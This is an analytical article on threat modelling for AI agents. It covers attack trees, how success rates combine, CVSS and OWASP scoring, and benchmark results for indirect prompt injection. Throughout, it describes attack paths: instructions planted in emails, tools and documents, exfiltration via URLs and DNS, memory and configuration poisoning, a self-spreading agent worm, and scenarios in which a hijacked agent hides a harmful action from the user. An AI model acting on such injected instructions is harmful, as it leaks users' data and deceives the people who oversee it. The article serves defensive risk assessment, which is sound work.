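The value of 3 for the overloaded service has the same weakness as the 3 for stolen records. The competitor has moderate skill, so the tables give 3 only if running a demanding query takes high skill, and 6 otherwise.

All three trees involve the database or access to it, but each needs a different remedy. The container doesn't block the attacks in the two database trees, because the agent must be able to reach the database. The read-only role doesn't prevent theft, which only requires reading.

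### Lowering a leaf and removing a branch

Some controls lower the success rate on a leaf. If a detector catches nine out of ten planted instructions, the tenth still reaches the model, and the attacker can then use whatever tools the agent has. Other controls remove a branch. For example, a read-only database account blocks every change, whatever led the model to request it. Van hamme and colleagues recommend relying mainly on limits to what the agent can do, because no known defence stops every injection.

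The effect of removing a branch depends on the node above it. The exits for stolen data are alternatives under an OR node, so blocking web requests from the shell left the risk of theft at 9. To prevent theft, the owner has to close every exit or remove something else the attack requires, such as the agent's access to the records.

MATRA's three grades do not separate an unlikely branch from an impossible one. Low is the bottom grade, so a harm with High impact can never score below 3. Stolen records and corrupted records both end at 3, even though output sanitising, which guards against theft, may miss some data encoded in a web address, while the read-only account, which guards against corruption, blocks every write without having to detect anything. An owner could mark a removed branch separately on the tree and record what rules it out, such as "the agent has no other database login".

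Removing a branch can also stop attacks the analyst did not think of. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports 205 attacks on QClaw, a variant of OpenClaw, of which 113 (55.1%) succeeded. Among attacks that tried to get data out, 80% succeeded. These attacks used email, remote-login connections and DNS lookups, which can carry data hidden in the website name being looked up. An owner who blocked only ordinary web requests would leave most of these routes open. Cutting off a container's network closes all of them for the programs inside it, but not for the email tool outside.

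### Why checking each component can miss the path

Many security teams review software with STRIDE, a checklist developed at Microsoft. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In a component-by-component review, the team applies the list to each part of the system.

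Christian Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, shows how an agent can pass such a review and still be unsafe. (Schneider is a security architect and should not be confused with Bruce Schneier.) The example is an office assistant similar to Microsoft 365 Copilot:

- The email connection requires a login and has limited access.
- The retrieval system filters the documents it collects.
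- Only authorised people can change the model's standing instructions.
- The tools are on an approved list and check permissions.

An attack like EchoLeak can pass through all four parts even when each looks sound on its own, because an outsider's email becomes retrieved text, the text changes the model's goal, and an approved tool or an ordinary reply carries the data out. A reviewer who looks only at the email connection has no reason to consider what the model will do with a message two steps later. Schneider argues that applying STRIDE to the whole path would expose the attack, so the main problem is reviewing one part at a time.

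EchoLeak is an imperfect example of this, because Microsoft's email classifier and link filter both failed at their own jobs. Testing either one thoroughly might have revealed a weakness, but only the attack path shows how much damage that weakness could do. In *Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 talk at the TROOPERS security conference, Schneider recommended keeping STRIDE for reviewing individual components and adding attack paths to it.

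Threat lists have a similar weakness. OpenClaw's own threat analysis, the *MITRE ATLAS framework* page, rates threats one at a time. For example, it rates the risk that an attacker finds a gateway exposed to the internet as Medium. Finding a gateway does no harm in itself, so the rating means little until someone works out what the attacker could do next. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) also argues for assessing the whole attack path, and uses attack-defence trees that cover the users, the web application, the model and its tools.

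Schneider's method for finding these paths starts from the entry points. The analyst sorts the system into five zones: inputs, planning, tool use, memory and communication between agents. For each entry point, the analyst imagines a specific attack and follows it from zone to zone, asking what could go wrong, which control would stop it and what would happen if that control failed. The analyst then turns the most serious paths into attack trees, attaches controls to them, tests the design by supposing that each control fails, and checks whether any session combines all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

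MATRA works in the opposite direction, from the harm back to the entry point. An owner can use both directions and compare the results. A path that leads to none of the listed harms may reveal a harm the owner forgot. If no path reaches a listed harm, that harm may be well protected, or the owner may have missed an entry point.

Schneider also warns against vague roots such as "attacker compromises the agent", and suggests writing each goal as a short story about who wants what, and why. In one of these, the author of a malicious tool wants a developer's agent to hand over its credentials, so that the author can publish tampered code in the developer's name. The attack has four requirements under an AND node:

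1. The developer installs the tool.
2. Malicious instructions reach the agent, either in the tool's original description or through a later change to an approved tool.
3. The tool can reach the stored credentials.
4. The agent can connect to the attacker's server.

As a control for the second requirement, the owner can store a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at approval and reject the tool if the description later changes. But the tool's author could change what the tool does without changing its description, and the fingerprint would still match. The tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each kind of change.

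Schneider recommends switching controls on and off in a finished tree and recalculating the result. On one slide in the TROOPERS talk, the likelihood of data theft rises eightfold when the owner removes a network allow-list. The slide gives no measurement to support this figure, so it illustrates the technique but is not evidence of how well allow-lists work.

### Limits of the method

A tree can contain only the attacks its author knows about or finds in a catalogue. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but point out that the tree's structure makes gaps easier to fill. When researchers discover a new technique, the analyst can see which objectives it serves and which harms it affects.

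Automation may help with coverage. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that reads a program's source code, draws attack trees, matches the steps to published catalogues and suggests defences. People review its work at three points, and they would still have to supply facts the code may not contain, such as whether the developer's messaging app previews links.

Records of known attacks are another check. MITRE (2026) combined the attack paths from its investigations of OpenClaw into one graph. The common techniques included both types of prompt injection, the use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration. In MATRA's example, a configuration change that weakens security is one of the nine harms and has its own root. It could also be a step towards the others, because an attacker who can change the settings may be able to switch off the container and then use the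 shell to send out customer records.

The ratings are expert judgements, and Van hamme and colleagues did not test them by attacking the system. They used three broad grades to limit subjectivity and suggest adding data from security tests. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) has already tested OpenClaw, running 12 attack scenarios with four models on a live copy connected to services such as Gmail and the payment company Stripe. The average attack success rate was 24.6% before any poisoning, and between 64% and 74% once the attacker had poisoned any one of three parts of the agent's stored state: its capabilities, identity or knowledge.

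Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether 24.6% is Moderate or High, and in the combination table that choice changes a vector's likelihood whenever the capability fit is Low or Moderate. The measurements also suggest that MATRA's example understates the danger of a poisoned memory. It rates that harm Moderate, lower than the other eight, but poisoning an agent's stored state made other attacks 2.5 to 3 times as successful. Memory poisoning, like a configuration change, belongs in the other trees as a step as well as at the root of its own.

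Van hamme and colleagues modelled a single agent and say that their method may need extending for systems of several agents. Schneider sketches a tree for one such system, which handles customer service. A customer's message contains hidden instructions, the agent that receives it passes them along, and another agent with the power to change accounts acts on them because they came from another agent in the system. A supervising agent records the change as normal. Each hand-off is a requirement under an AND node, which may make the attack look unlikely. But Schneider gives no ratings for the hand-offs, and an owner cannot safely take them from tests of single agents. Some of the models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested resisted a poisoned document but obeyed another agent.

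## How do numbers on the leaves become a number at the root?

In MATRA's trees, an analyst chooses the grades by judgement. An owner who has measured success rates can put those on the leaves instead, but still has to combine them. As in Schneier's and MATRA's trees, the calculation runs from the leaves up to the root, with one formula for OR nodes and another for AND nodes. Several pairs of formulas are available, and their results on the example below range from 0.96% to 6.4% because each pair calculates a different quantity.

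### An example with six leaves

Suppose that an attacker wants a company's support agent to send out customers' records. The owner has a success rate for each of four ways in and two ways out (the figures are invented):

- Customer records leave the system (the root; both steps are necessary, in this order)
  - Hijack the model (any one branch is enough)
    - Instructions in a support email: 5%
    - Instructions on a web page: 2%
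    - Instructions in a tool's output: 1%
    - Instructions in a shared document: 3%
  - Get the data out (any one branch is enough)
    - Send a message to an outside address: 50%
    - Request a web page whose address contains the data: 20%

The root is a sequential AND node because the attacker can't use any way of getting the data out until the model follows their instructions. The success rates for those ways out therefore apply only to runs in which the attacker has already hijacked the model. A message gets the data out in half of those runs, which is a much smaller share of all runs.

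### Feasibility, cost and graded scores

With Schneier's labels "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible if at least one of its children is, and an AND node is possible if all of its children are. Every leaf in the example has a rate above zero, so the root is possible. The owner learns that an attack exists, but not how often it would work.

With costs, the formulas are:

- OR: the lowest of the children's costs, min(c₁, c₂, …)
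- AND: the sum of the children's costs, c₁ + c₂ + …

If the cheapest way in costs $100 and the cheapest way out costs $20, the root's value is $120, the least an attacker could spend to carry out the attack.

Grades such as Low, Moderate and High need a different treatment. Adding or multiplying them makes little sense, because nobody has said how much more likely High is than Moderate. MATRA's max-min rule only compares them:

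- OR: the highest of the children's scores, max(s₁, s₂, …)
- AND: the lowest of the children's scores, min(s₁, s₂, …)

The root gets the score of the hardest step on the easiest path. In the example, the easiest way in scores 5% and the easiest way out scores 50%, so the root gets 5%.

Jhawar and colleagues extended the bottom-up procedure to give sequential AND nodes their own formula, which some measures need. Their example is the shortest time an attack can take. If two steps take three hours and five hours, an attacker who can do both at once needs five hours, but one who has to finish the first before starting the second needs eight. The formulas for feasibility, cost and probability are the same whether or not the steps are ordered. When they are ordered, though, the probability on a later step is the chance that it succeeds given that the earlier steps worked.

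### Two rules for probabilities

An OR node fails only if every child fails. For an attacker who tries everything, the formulas are therefore:

- OR: one minus the product of the failure chances, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…
- AND: the product of the success chances, p₁ × p₂ × …

The probability that all four ways in fail is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.894, so at least one succeeds 10.6% of the time. The probability that both ways out fail is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so at least one succeeds 60% of the time. The root's value is 10.6% × 60% = 6.4%. This calculation carries the union probability up through the tree and assumes that the vectors succeed or fail independently, which may not be true.

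Adding the rates is a quick check on the OR formula. The ways in add up to 11%, only slightly above the correct 10.6%, because two attacks with low success rates rarely both succeed. The ways out add up to 70%, well above the correct 60%, so the check works only when the rates are small.

Now suppose the attacker gets one attempt, with one way in and one way out, and knows which are best. An AND node's probability is still the product of its children's probabilities, but an OR node's is now the highest of its children's. The email succeeds 5% of the time and the message 50%, so the best path succeeds 2.5% of the time.

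According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of attack-tree methods, Yager thought it unrealistic in most situations to assume that an attacker tries everything. The assumption is more plausible for attacks on an agent, since someone who has written instructions for an email can put similar ones in a shared document with little extra work.

The extra attempt is worth making only because attacks can fail. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) compares a model where every step is certain to work with one where steps can fail. A second way of achieving the same thing often just adds to the attacker's costs in the first model, but it raises the chance of success in the second. In the example, an attacker who uses both the email and the shared document hijacks the model 7.9% of the time, up from 5% with the email alone.

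Another option is to average the rates at each OR node and multiply the averages. The ways in average 2.75% and the ways out average 35%, which gives 0.96%. This is the success rate of an attacker who picks one way in and one way out at random, and few owners need to plan for that attacker.

The choice of rule can also change which defence looks best. The table shows what happens to each result if the owner blocks the 5% way in or the 50% way out. (The averages cover only the vectors that remain.)

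| Rule | Question it answers | No change | 5% way in blocked | 50% way out blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union probability | How often does an attacker who tries everything succeed? | 6.4% | 3.5% | 2.1% |
| Best single path | How often does an attacker with one well-chosen attempt succeed? | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Max-min | How hard is the hardest step on the easiest path? | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| Product of averages | How often does an attacker who picks at random succeed? | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.55% |

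Blocking the way out is the better defence against both the attacker who tries everything and the one who gets a single attempt. Under max-min it appears to achieve nothing, because the remaining way out, at 20%, is still easier than any way in. An owner who relied on max-min would block the email instead and miss the larger improvement. The 5% is also not usable as an estimate of how often attacks succeed, because it is too high for the attacker with one attempt and too low for the attacker who tries everything.

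### When the drawing changes the answer

Two analysts can draw the same set of attacks as different trees. One might put the ways in and the ways out in separate groups, as in the example above. Another might list the eight complete attacks, each pairing one way in with one way out, under a single OR node. Both trees describe the same attacks, so the root should have the same value in each.

Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), worked out when it will. They treated a tree as nothing more than the set of attacks it describes, and regarded the grouping as a leftover of how the analyst happened to work. They then proved that bottom-up calculation gives the same value for every drawing of the same attacks if the formulas meet two conditions. The order and grouping of a node's children must make no difference, and the AND formula must distribute over the OR formula, just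 as multiplication distributes over addition in ordinary arithmetic:

x AND (y OR z) = (x AND y) OR (x AND z)

Least cost satisfies the distributive law, because x + min(y, z) always equals min(x + y, x + z). Feasibility, max-min and the best single path also satisfy it.

Mauw and Oostdijk gave the cost of defending against every attack as an example where the calculation fails. A defender can stop an attack that needs several steps by blocking the cheapest one, so an AND node takes the minimum. The defender has to block every alternative, so an OR node takes the sum. Suppose an attacker needs a way in and a way out, and there are two ways in, which cost $4,000 each to block, and one way out, which costs $3,000. With the ways in grouped together, the calculation compares $8,000 with $3,000 and correctly returns $3,000, since blocking the way out stops both attacks. If the analyst lists the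 two attacks separately, each costs $3,000 to stop, and the total is $6,000 because it counts the cost of blocking the way out twice.

Mauw and Oostdijk wrote that all reasonable attributes met in practice satisfy their conditions, but union probability is a common exception. The example gives 6.4% in the grouped drawing, but 7.5% when the OR formula is applied to the success rates of the eight complete attacks, which range from 0.2% to 2.5%. With one way out (success rate x) and two ways in (success rates y and z), the grouped drawing gives xy + xz − xyz, while the list of complete attacks gives xy + xz − x²yz, which is larger unless x is 0 or 1.

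The list gives the wrong rate because it includes each way in twice and each way out four times, and the formula treats every appearance as a new attempt. The correct rate is 6.4% for an attacker who tries each vector once. Union probability can safely be calculated from the bottom up if the leaves are independent and each appears in the tree only once. An owner who lists the complete attack paths and combines their rates as if the paths shared no leaves will get the wrong result.

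### A leaf that two branches share

Sometimes the same step belongs in two places in the tree. Suppose the attacker needs the agent to look up the records and to send them out. A single hijack has a 5% chance of making the agent do both, and everything else is certain to work. If the analyst puts the hijack under each requirement, the AND formula gives 5% × 5% = 0.25%. The right answer is 5%, twenty times as high, because one success satisfies both requirements.

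Under an OR node, the error overstates the risk instead of understating it. Suppose a hijacked agent opens the customer database 40% of the time, and both ways of getting the data out depend on this step. Once the database is open, one way works 50% of the time and the other 20%. If the analyst repeats the database step in each branch, the branches come to 20% and 8%, and the OR formula combines them into 26.4%. The correct figure is 40% × 60% = 24%, where 60% is the chance that at least one way works once the database is open.

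Repeated steps can also distort costs. A $100 step that appears under both children of an AND node adds $200 to the total. This is right if the attacker has to do the step twice, which is how Mauw and Oostdijk interpreted repeated steps. They noted that if the attacker had to do the step only once, the AND formula would also have to leave a value unchanged when combining it with itself.

*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that bottom-up calculation works on trees with shared leaves if both the AND and OR formulas meet this requirement. Max-min meets it, since the higher of 5% and 5% is 5% and so is the lower. Feasibility meets it too, but cost and both kinds of probability fail because of their AND formulas. This is an advantage of max-min, and perhaps a reason to prefer it for a rough tree in which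 nobody has checked for repeats.

The easiest remedy for the other rules is to redraw the tree so that the shared leaf appears once, higher up, as the hijack does in the six-leaf example. If that is impossible, the analyst can split the calculation into cases. For the database, there is a 40% chance that the agent opens it, in which case the root's value is 60%. Otherwise the value is zero, so the overall result is 24%. Every further shared leaf doubles the number of cases. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues handle this with a binary decision diagram, which branches on one leaf at a time and merges cases that lead to the same result. These diagrams are usually compact, but in the worst case their size grows exponentially with the number of leaves. The researchers left efficient calculation as an open problem for trees that have both shared leaves and sequential AND nodes.

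Shared leaves also occur when an owner joins several trees to estimate the chance of any harm. In MATRA's example, record theft and database overload both begin with someone manipulating the model. If one planted instruction could lead to either, putting the two roots under an OR node and applying the formula would count the same hijack twice.

### Published vulnerability scores as leaf values

An owner who has run no tests still needs numbers for the leaves. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, March 2026) uses scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the security industry's standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. It applies them to attack-defence trees for a healthcare assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools. Each tree has a different root: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health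 records, or blocking access to them.

Every leaf gets an exploitability score, which measures how easily an attacker can carry out the step:

E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Version 3.1 of CVSS fixes the weight of each factor:

- AV is how close the attacker has to be. It is 0.85 for an attack over a network and falls to 0.2 for one that requires physical contact. (CVSS calls this factor "attack vector", a narrower use of the phrase.)
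- AC is the attack's complexity, 0.77 if low and 0.44 if high.
- PR is the access the attacker needs beforehand, 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary account and 0.27 for an administrator's.
- UI is 0.85 if the attack needs no action by a user and 0.62 if it does.

The easiest possible attack scores 3.89. To choose the factors for a leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi look for a published flaw that an attacker would exploit in a similar way. If several flaws fit, they use the most exploitable one, and if none fits, they adapt the closest one and record their reasons. A leaf's score is therefore based on comparable flaws in other software. The score is also not a probability, so a step that scores 3 is not necessarily twice as likely to succeed as one that scores 1.5.

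The scores move up the tree by the max-min rule, with the minimum at sequential AND nodes as well. The damage enters only at the root, through the standard CVSS formula:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each root has a high loss (0.56) of one kind and none of the others, so the impact is always 3.60. The final score is exploitability plus impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Nagaraja and Bahsi keep impact out of the lower nodes because a step such as hijacking a user's session occurs in several trees and leads to different harms. Scoring the damage at each step would also count it more than once along a path.

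For prompt injection, the attacker first needs control of what reaches the model, and the tree offers five ways to get it:

- taking over the user's computer (3.89)
- stealing the user's login (2.84)
- being a malicious user (2.84)
- intercepting the web session (2.22)
- stealing an access key (2.07)

The highest score is 3.89. Carrying out the injection also scores 3.89, so the path does too, and adding the impact gives 7.5.

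Thirteen of the 15 branches scored in the paper end at exactly 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute this to the identical impact values and to their choice of attacks, most of which work over a network without special access. They advise using the scores to compare a path before and after a defence is added, and the tree itself to see what makes each path dangerous. The max-min rule adds to the clustering because one leaf at 3.89 sets the value of an OR node regardless of the other leaves, so an assistant with five easy ways in would get the same score as an assistant with one.

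### Testing the majority rule

Nagaraja and Bahsi add their own rule for what they call preconditions, the alternative footholds that make the main attack (the execution step) possible. They reason that the execution step is easier from a stable foothold than from a fragile one. If more than half of the preconditions have low complexity, the execution step gets low complexity; otherwise, including when there is a tie, it gets high complexity. The execution step's other three factors don't change.

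Giving the attacker another option can lower the score. Suppose an attacker has a single precondition, with a score of 2.84 and low complexity. The execution step needs an ordinary user's account and also scores 2.84, so the path scores 2.84. The attacker then discovers a second, harder precondition, with a score of 1.62 and high complexity. The easier precondition still scores 2.84, but the vote on complexity is now tied at one each, so the execution step's complexity becomes high. This lowers the step's score, and therefore the path's, to 1.62. With an impact of 3.60, the final score drops from 6.5 to 5.3.

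Yet the attacker can still use the original route. In attack trees with ordinary AND and OR nodes, adding steps to a successful attack never makes it fail, a property Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call coherence. By the same logic, an extra option under an OR node cannot hurt the attacker, so a score that measures the attacker's prospects should not fall when one is added. The rule also raises the path's score from 1.62 back to 2.84 if the defender blocks the harder precondition, as though the repair had made the system less safe.

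Breaking ties towards high complexity is optimistic for a defender, because high complexity lowers the score, though the paper describes it as conservative. One of the paper's examples has two low-complexity preconditions, and the defender makes one of them harder. The resulting tie raises the execution step's complexity and, for the factors in the example, cuts its score from 2.84 to 1.62, although nobody has added a defence to that step. Nagaraja and Bahsi explain that a less secure foothold gives the attacker a less favourable environment. That is true of an attacker who uses the hardened precondition, but attackers can still use the other one.

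The analyst can keep the idea behind the rule without the vote by scoring each precondition together with the execution step, giving that step the precondition's complexity, and taking the highest result. In the first example, the easier route scores 2.84 and the harder one 1.62, so the path stays at 2.84. Adding a route can never lower the maximum. Recalculating the paper's prompt-injection defences this way leaves every published path score unchanged, but the flaw could easily affect another owner's tree, particularly one with only two or three preconditions.

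### Comparing sets of defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi model each defence as a change to one or more CVSS factors. For example, requiring a second proof of identity at login raises the access an attacker needs from an ordinary account to an administrator's. They exclude logging, alerts and regular key replacement, which limit the damage or shorten an attack but do not make a single attempt harder.

They then compare four sets of defences on two paths to interfering with medical procedures. One path is prompt injection, and the other is orchestration errors, in which the attacker tampers with the software that passes tasks between the model and its tools. The table gives the exploitability of each path, with the final score in brackets.

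| Defences | Prompt injection | Orchestration errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 (7.5) | 3.89 (7.5) |
| Main preconditions only | 2.84 (6.5) | 2.84 (6.5) |
| All preconditions | 1.62 (5.3) | 1.62 (5.3) |
| Execution step only | 2.22 (5.9) | 1.62 (5.3) |
| All preconditions and execution step | 1.62 (5.3) | 1.62 (5.3) |

For prompt injection, protecting only the main precondition means tying each session to a known device. This makes an attack through a user's computer much harder, but the path's score falls only to 2.84 because the attacker can steal a login instead, much as Schneier's burglar switched branches. Protecting all five preconditions lowers the score to 1.62.

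The defences on the execution step include cleaning up incoming text and marking outside content as data. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume these turn a low-complexity attack into a high-complexity one, but they did not test this by attacking a system. Attack success rates measured before and after adding such a defence would be better evidence than the drop from 3.89 to 2.22.

The paper also rates each defence's cost from 1 to 4. For a set of defences, it gives a range from the cheapest item to the most expensive, which can mislead. Protecting the main precondition against prompt injection is rated "3", and protecting all of them is rated "2–3". The larger set must cost more, because it contains the same device control plus several others, but its range makes it look cheaper. An owner would need to add up the actual costs to compare the two sets.

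Adding human approval of important actions to the protected preconditions leaves the prompt-injection score at 1.62. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this result useful because it helps the owner avoid paying twice for the same reduction, though they still see approval as a worthwhile last resort. The score doesn't change because AND nodes take the minimum. If an attacker gets in 10% of the time and then succeeds half the time, the overall success rate is 5%. Human approval that halves the success rate of the later step lowers the overall rate to 2.5%, but the minimum stays at 10%. An owner who wants fewer successful attacks could therefore wrongly reject a defence that prevents half of them.

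### The averages in OWASP's agent score

OWASP, the non-profit behind the Top 10 for agents, has a scoring system that starts from CVSS and adjusts it for agents. Version 0.8 came out in March 2026, as *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) records. It does average its factors. The assessor scores the agent on ten characteristics, including autonomy, access to tools, long-term memory and opacity, with 0 for absent, 0.5 for partial and 1 for full. The ten scores count equally, and their mean determines how much of the gap between the CVSS score and 10 to add:

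Score = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × mean × threat] × mitigation

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. The mitigation multiplier ranges from 1 for weak defences to 0.67 for strong ones. In one of OWASP's examples, a disgruntled employee poisons the document collection that a public relations agent relies on. The flaw has a CVSS score of 5.8 and the agent's ten characteristics average 0.75, which raises the score to 8.9.

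Averaging did more harm in version 0.5, from 2025, in which OWASP took the plain average of the CVSS score and the total for the ten characteristics. A critical flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4, in an agent whose characteristics totalled 4, scored 6.7, which is Medium. In the newer formula, the agent's characteristics can only raise the score, and the same flaw scores 9.6 if attackers are already exploiting it and the defences are weak.

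The equal weights are still a problem because some characteristics matter far more than others for a given harm. Suppose two agents each have a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0 and a working demonstration. The first can only read, and a person approves everything it does, but it scores fully on memory, context, unpredictability, opacity and contact with other agents, and half on its use of language. Its mean is 0.55 and its final score is 7.7, or High. The second uses powerful tools without approval, takes instructions in plain language, and scores half on unpredictability and opacity and zero on the rest. Its mean is 0.4 and its final score is 6.9, or Medium. Yet the second agent is the better target for an attacker who wants to delete records. A careful assessor might give it a higher CVSS score, since CVSS considers damage to connected systems, but the averaging would still lower its final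 score relative to the first agent's.

OWASP warns users not to average the final scores of different flaws. A step from 5 to 6 may not add the same harm as a step from 9 to 10, so the average has no clear meaning. The same objection applies to the ten characteristics, since "absent", "partial" and "full" are also grades. Nobody has shown that two partial characteristics are as dangerous as one full one.

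These scores also don't belong on the leaves of an attack tree. Each score already includes the damage that the flaw could do, so a path with three such leaves would count damage at every step. Nagaraja and Bahsi avoided this by adding impact only at the root. The mitigation multiplier is another problem because it never lowers the score by more than a third, on the view that no defence removes all the risk from an agent. But a control that removes a branch, such as a read-only database account, should reduce the leaf to zero.

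## What does an average success rate hide?

Unlike OWASP's grades, measured success rates have a meaningful average, which is the success rate of an attacker who picks a target at random. That average can still mislead, because real attackers choose their targets more carefully and a real agent may face a different mix of attacks from the one in the test.

### One benchmark, three surfaces

The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark for indirect prompt injection that covers coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results from the September version, which has 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that work on many different models. Each tries to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude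 Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model's successor in November.)

An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 1.0% of the time, the lowest rate in the comparison. The rates for the three surfaces are far apart:

| Surface | Success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Computer use | 4.1% |
| Coding | 0.3% |
| Tool use | 0.0% |
| All scenarios | 1.0% |

The overall success rate of 1.0% is about a quarter of the rate for an agent that only operates a desktop, and it is too high for an agent that only calls tools. If the 1.0% is a weighted average of the three surfaces, computer use must have between about 18% and 24% of the weight and contribute roughly three quarters or more of the 1.0%.

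Each surface's rate is also an average over scenarios. A mean of 1.0% over 37 equally weighted scenarios could come from a 1% rate in each, or from a 37% rate in one scenario and zero in the other 36. The breakdown by surface is also rough because it rests on very few successful attacks. Gray Swan recorded five successes in 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1, so one or two more in coding would have noticeably changed the coding rate.

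### The competition behind the benchmark

The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Gray Swan organised with several AI developers and government institutes. In it, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making about 272,000 attempts against 13 models across 41 scenarios (18 in tool use, 15 in coding and 8 in computer use).

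In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, and the participant wrote one piece of what the agent would read, such as an email, a file or part of a web page. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and concealed this from the user in its final answer. In one scenario, a user asks for a list of urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list.

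Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers rarely know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not study attacks that span several turns.

The success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are now out of date, but the results show how much an average can hide. Participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, despite its 0.5% average.

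Averaging across models also hid differences between surfaces. Overall, attacks succeeded most often in tool use (4.82%), followed by computer use (3.13%) and coding (2.51%). But Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least robust model in the competition, was much weaker in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%). Opus 4.5, the most robust, was also weaker in computer use (1.1% against 0.6%). Dziemian and colleagues call Opus 4.5 the only exception to the general pattern, although Gemini is also an exception by their own figures. An owner who relied on the overall rates would have misjudged which surface was weaker for both models.

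Each average is the number of successes divided by all attempts. Participants could switch between models and scenarios as they liked, so the scenarios they attempted more often count for more. Three models could not process images, so their averages leave out the computer use scenarios. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the rates. Most models faced between 130 and 160 participants, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of participants and the success rate.

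### The same average, different weaknesses

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that spreads from one OpenClaw agent to another. The attack succeeds if the new victim saves the attacker's instructions in its configuration file, carries them out when it next starts, and passes them on. The instructions can arrive through a web page, a malicious skill or a direct message from another agent. The researchers ran 150 trials for each route on each of five models, with up to three attempts per trial.

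| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

GLM-5 and Nemotron both have an average attack success rate of 56%, but no single vector succeeds at close to that rate. A malicious skill succeeds about nine times in ten against either model, and the other two vectors succeed about four times in ten.

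GLM-5 and Nemotron differ more in how they respond to particular goals than in their success rates by vector. For direct messages, the success rate against GLM-5 ranged from 16% to 62% depending on what the attacker wanted the agent to do, compared with 26% to 48% for Nemotron. The rates by vector differ by at most three percentage points, which could easily be chance, so they hardly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that the two models have distinct patterns, with Nemotron's resistance spread more evenly.

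The table also shows why an owner should look at the results for each vector before choosing a model. Kimi-K2.5's average is 16 points lower than GLM-5's, but about four fifths of that gap comes from skills. If the owner blocks skills from outside, the averages for the remaining vectors are 34% for Kimi-K2.5 and 39% for GLM-5, and the choice of model matters much less.

Two of Anthropic's models provide a clearer case of opposite weaknesses. Anthropic tested them with Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains on the test scenarios. These are the shares of all attempts that succeeded without prompt injection probes, the safeguards that inspect incoming content for planted instructions:

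| Model | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 2.25% |

When coding and computer use are weighted equally, Fable 5.1 averages 4.7% and Sonnet 5 averages 1.3%. If coding makes up only a fifth of an agent's exposure, both average about 1.9%, and with any smaller share, Fable 5.1 has the lower average. Pooling all the attempts would give coding 74% of the weight because the test has 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios.

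The 9.26% attack success rate is an average over two models. Safety classifiers sent 95% of Fable 5.1's coding requests to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, and attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those. None succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rate for an owner's agent may therefore depend on how often the agent's work triggers the classifiers.

### When the test changes

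In July, The Decoder reported a 2.0% attack success rate against Claude Opus 5. In Anthropic's September results, the rate was 4.8%. Both figures are for 15 attempts, but the test changed between the two reports.

Participants in Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to the models they are attacking, which puts those models at a disadvantage on the benchmark. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that the competitions did not target. By September it had dropped some older models for this reason, which made more data available for the benchmark and let it add nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The September tests also ran with the safety classifiers on, so a fallback model answered some requests.

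A few hard scenarios could account for the whole increase. If every scenario counts equally and the 28 older ones still averaged 2.0%, the nine new ones would have to average about 13.5% to produce an overall rate of 4.8%. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, and some of the new attacks may have raised the rates in older scenarios. The fallback seems a less likely cause. For Fable 5, attacks succeeded in 1.13% of runs that went to a fallback model and 1.43% of runs it handled itself, and for Fable 5.1 the two rates were almost identical. Anthropic gives no such breakdown for Opus 5.

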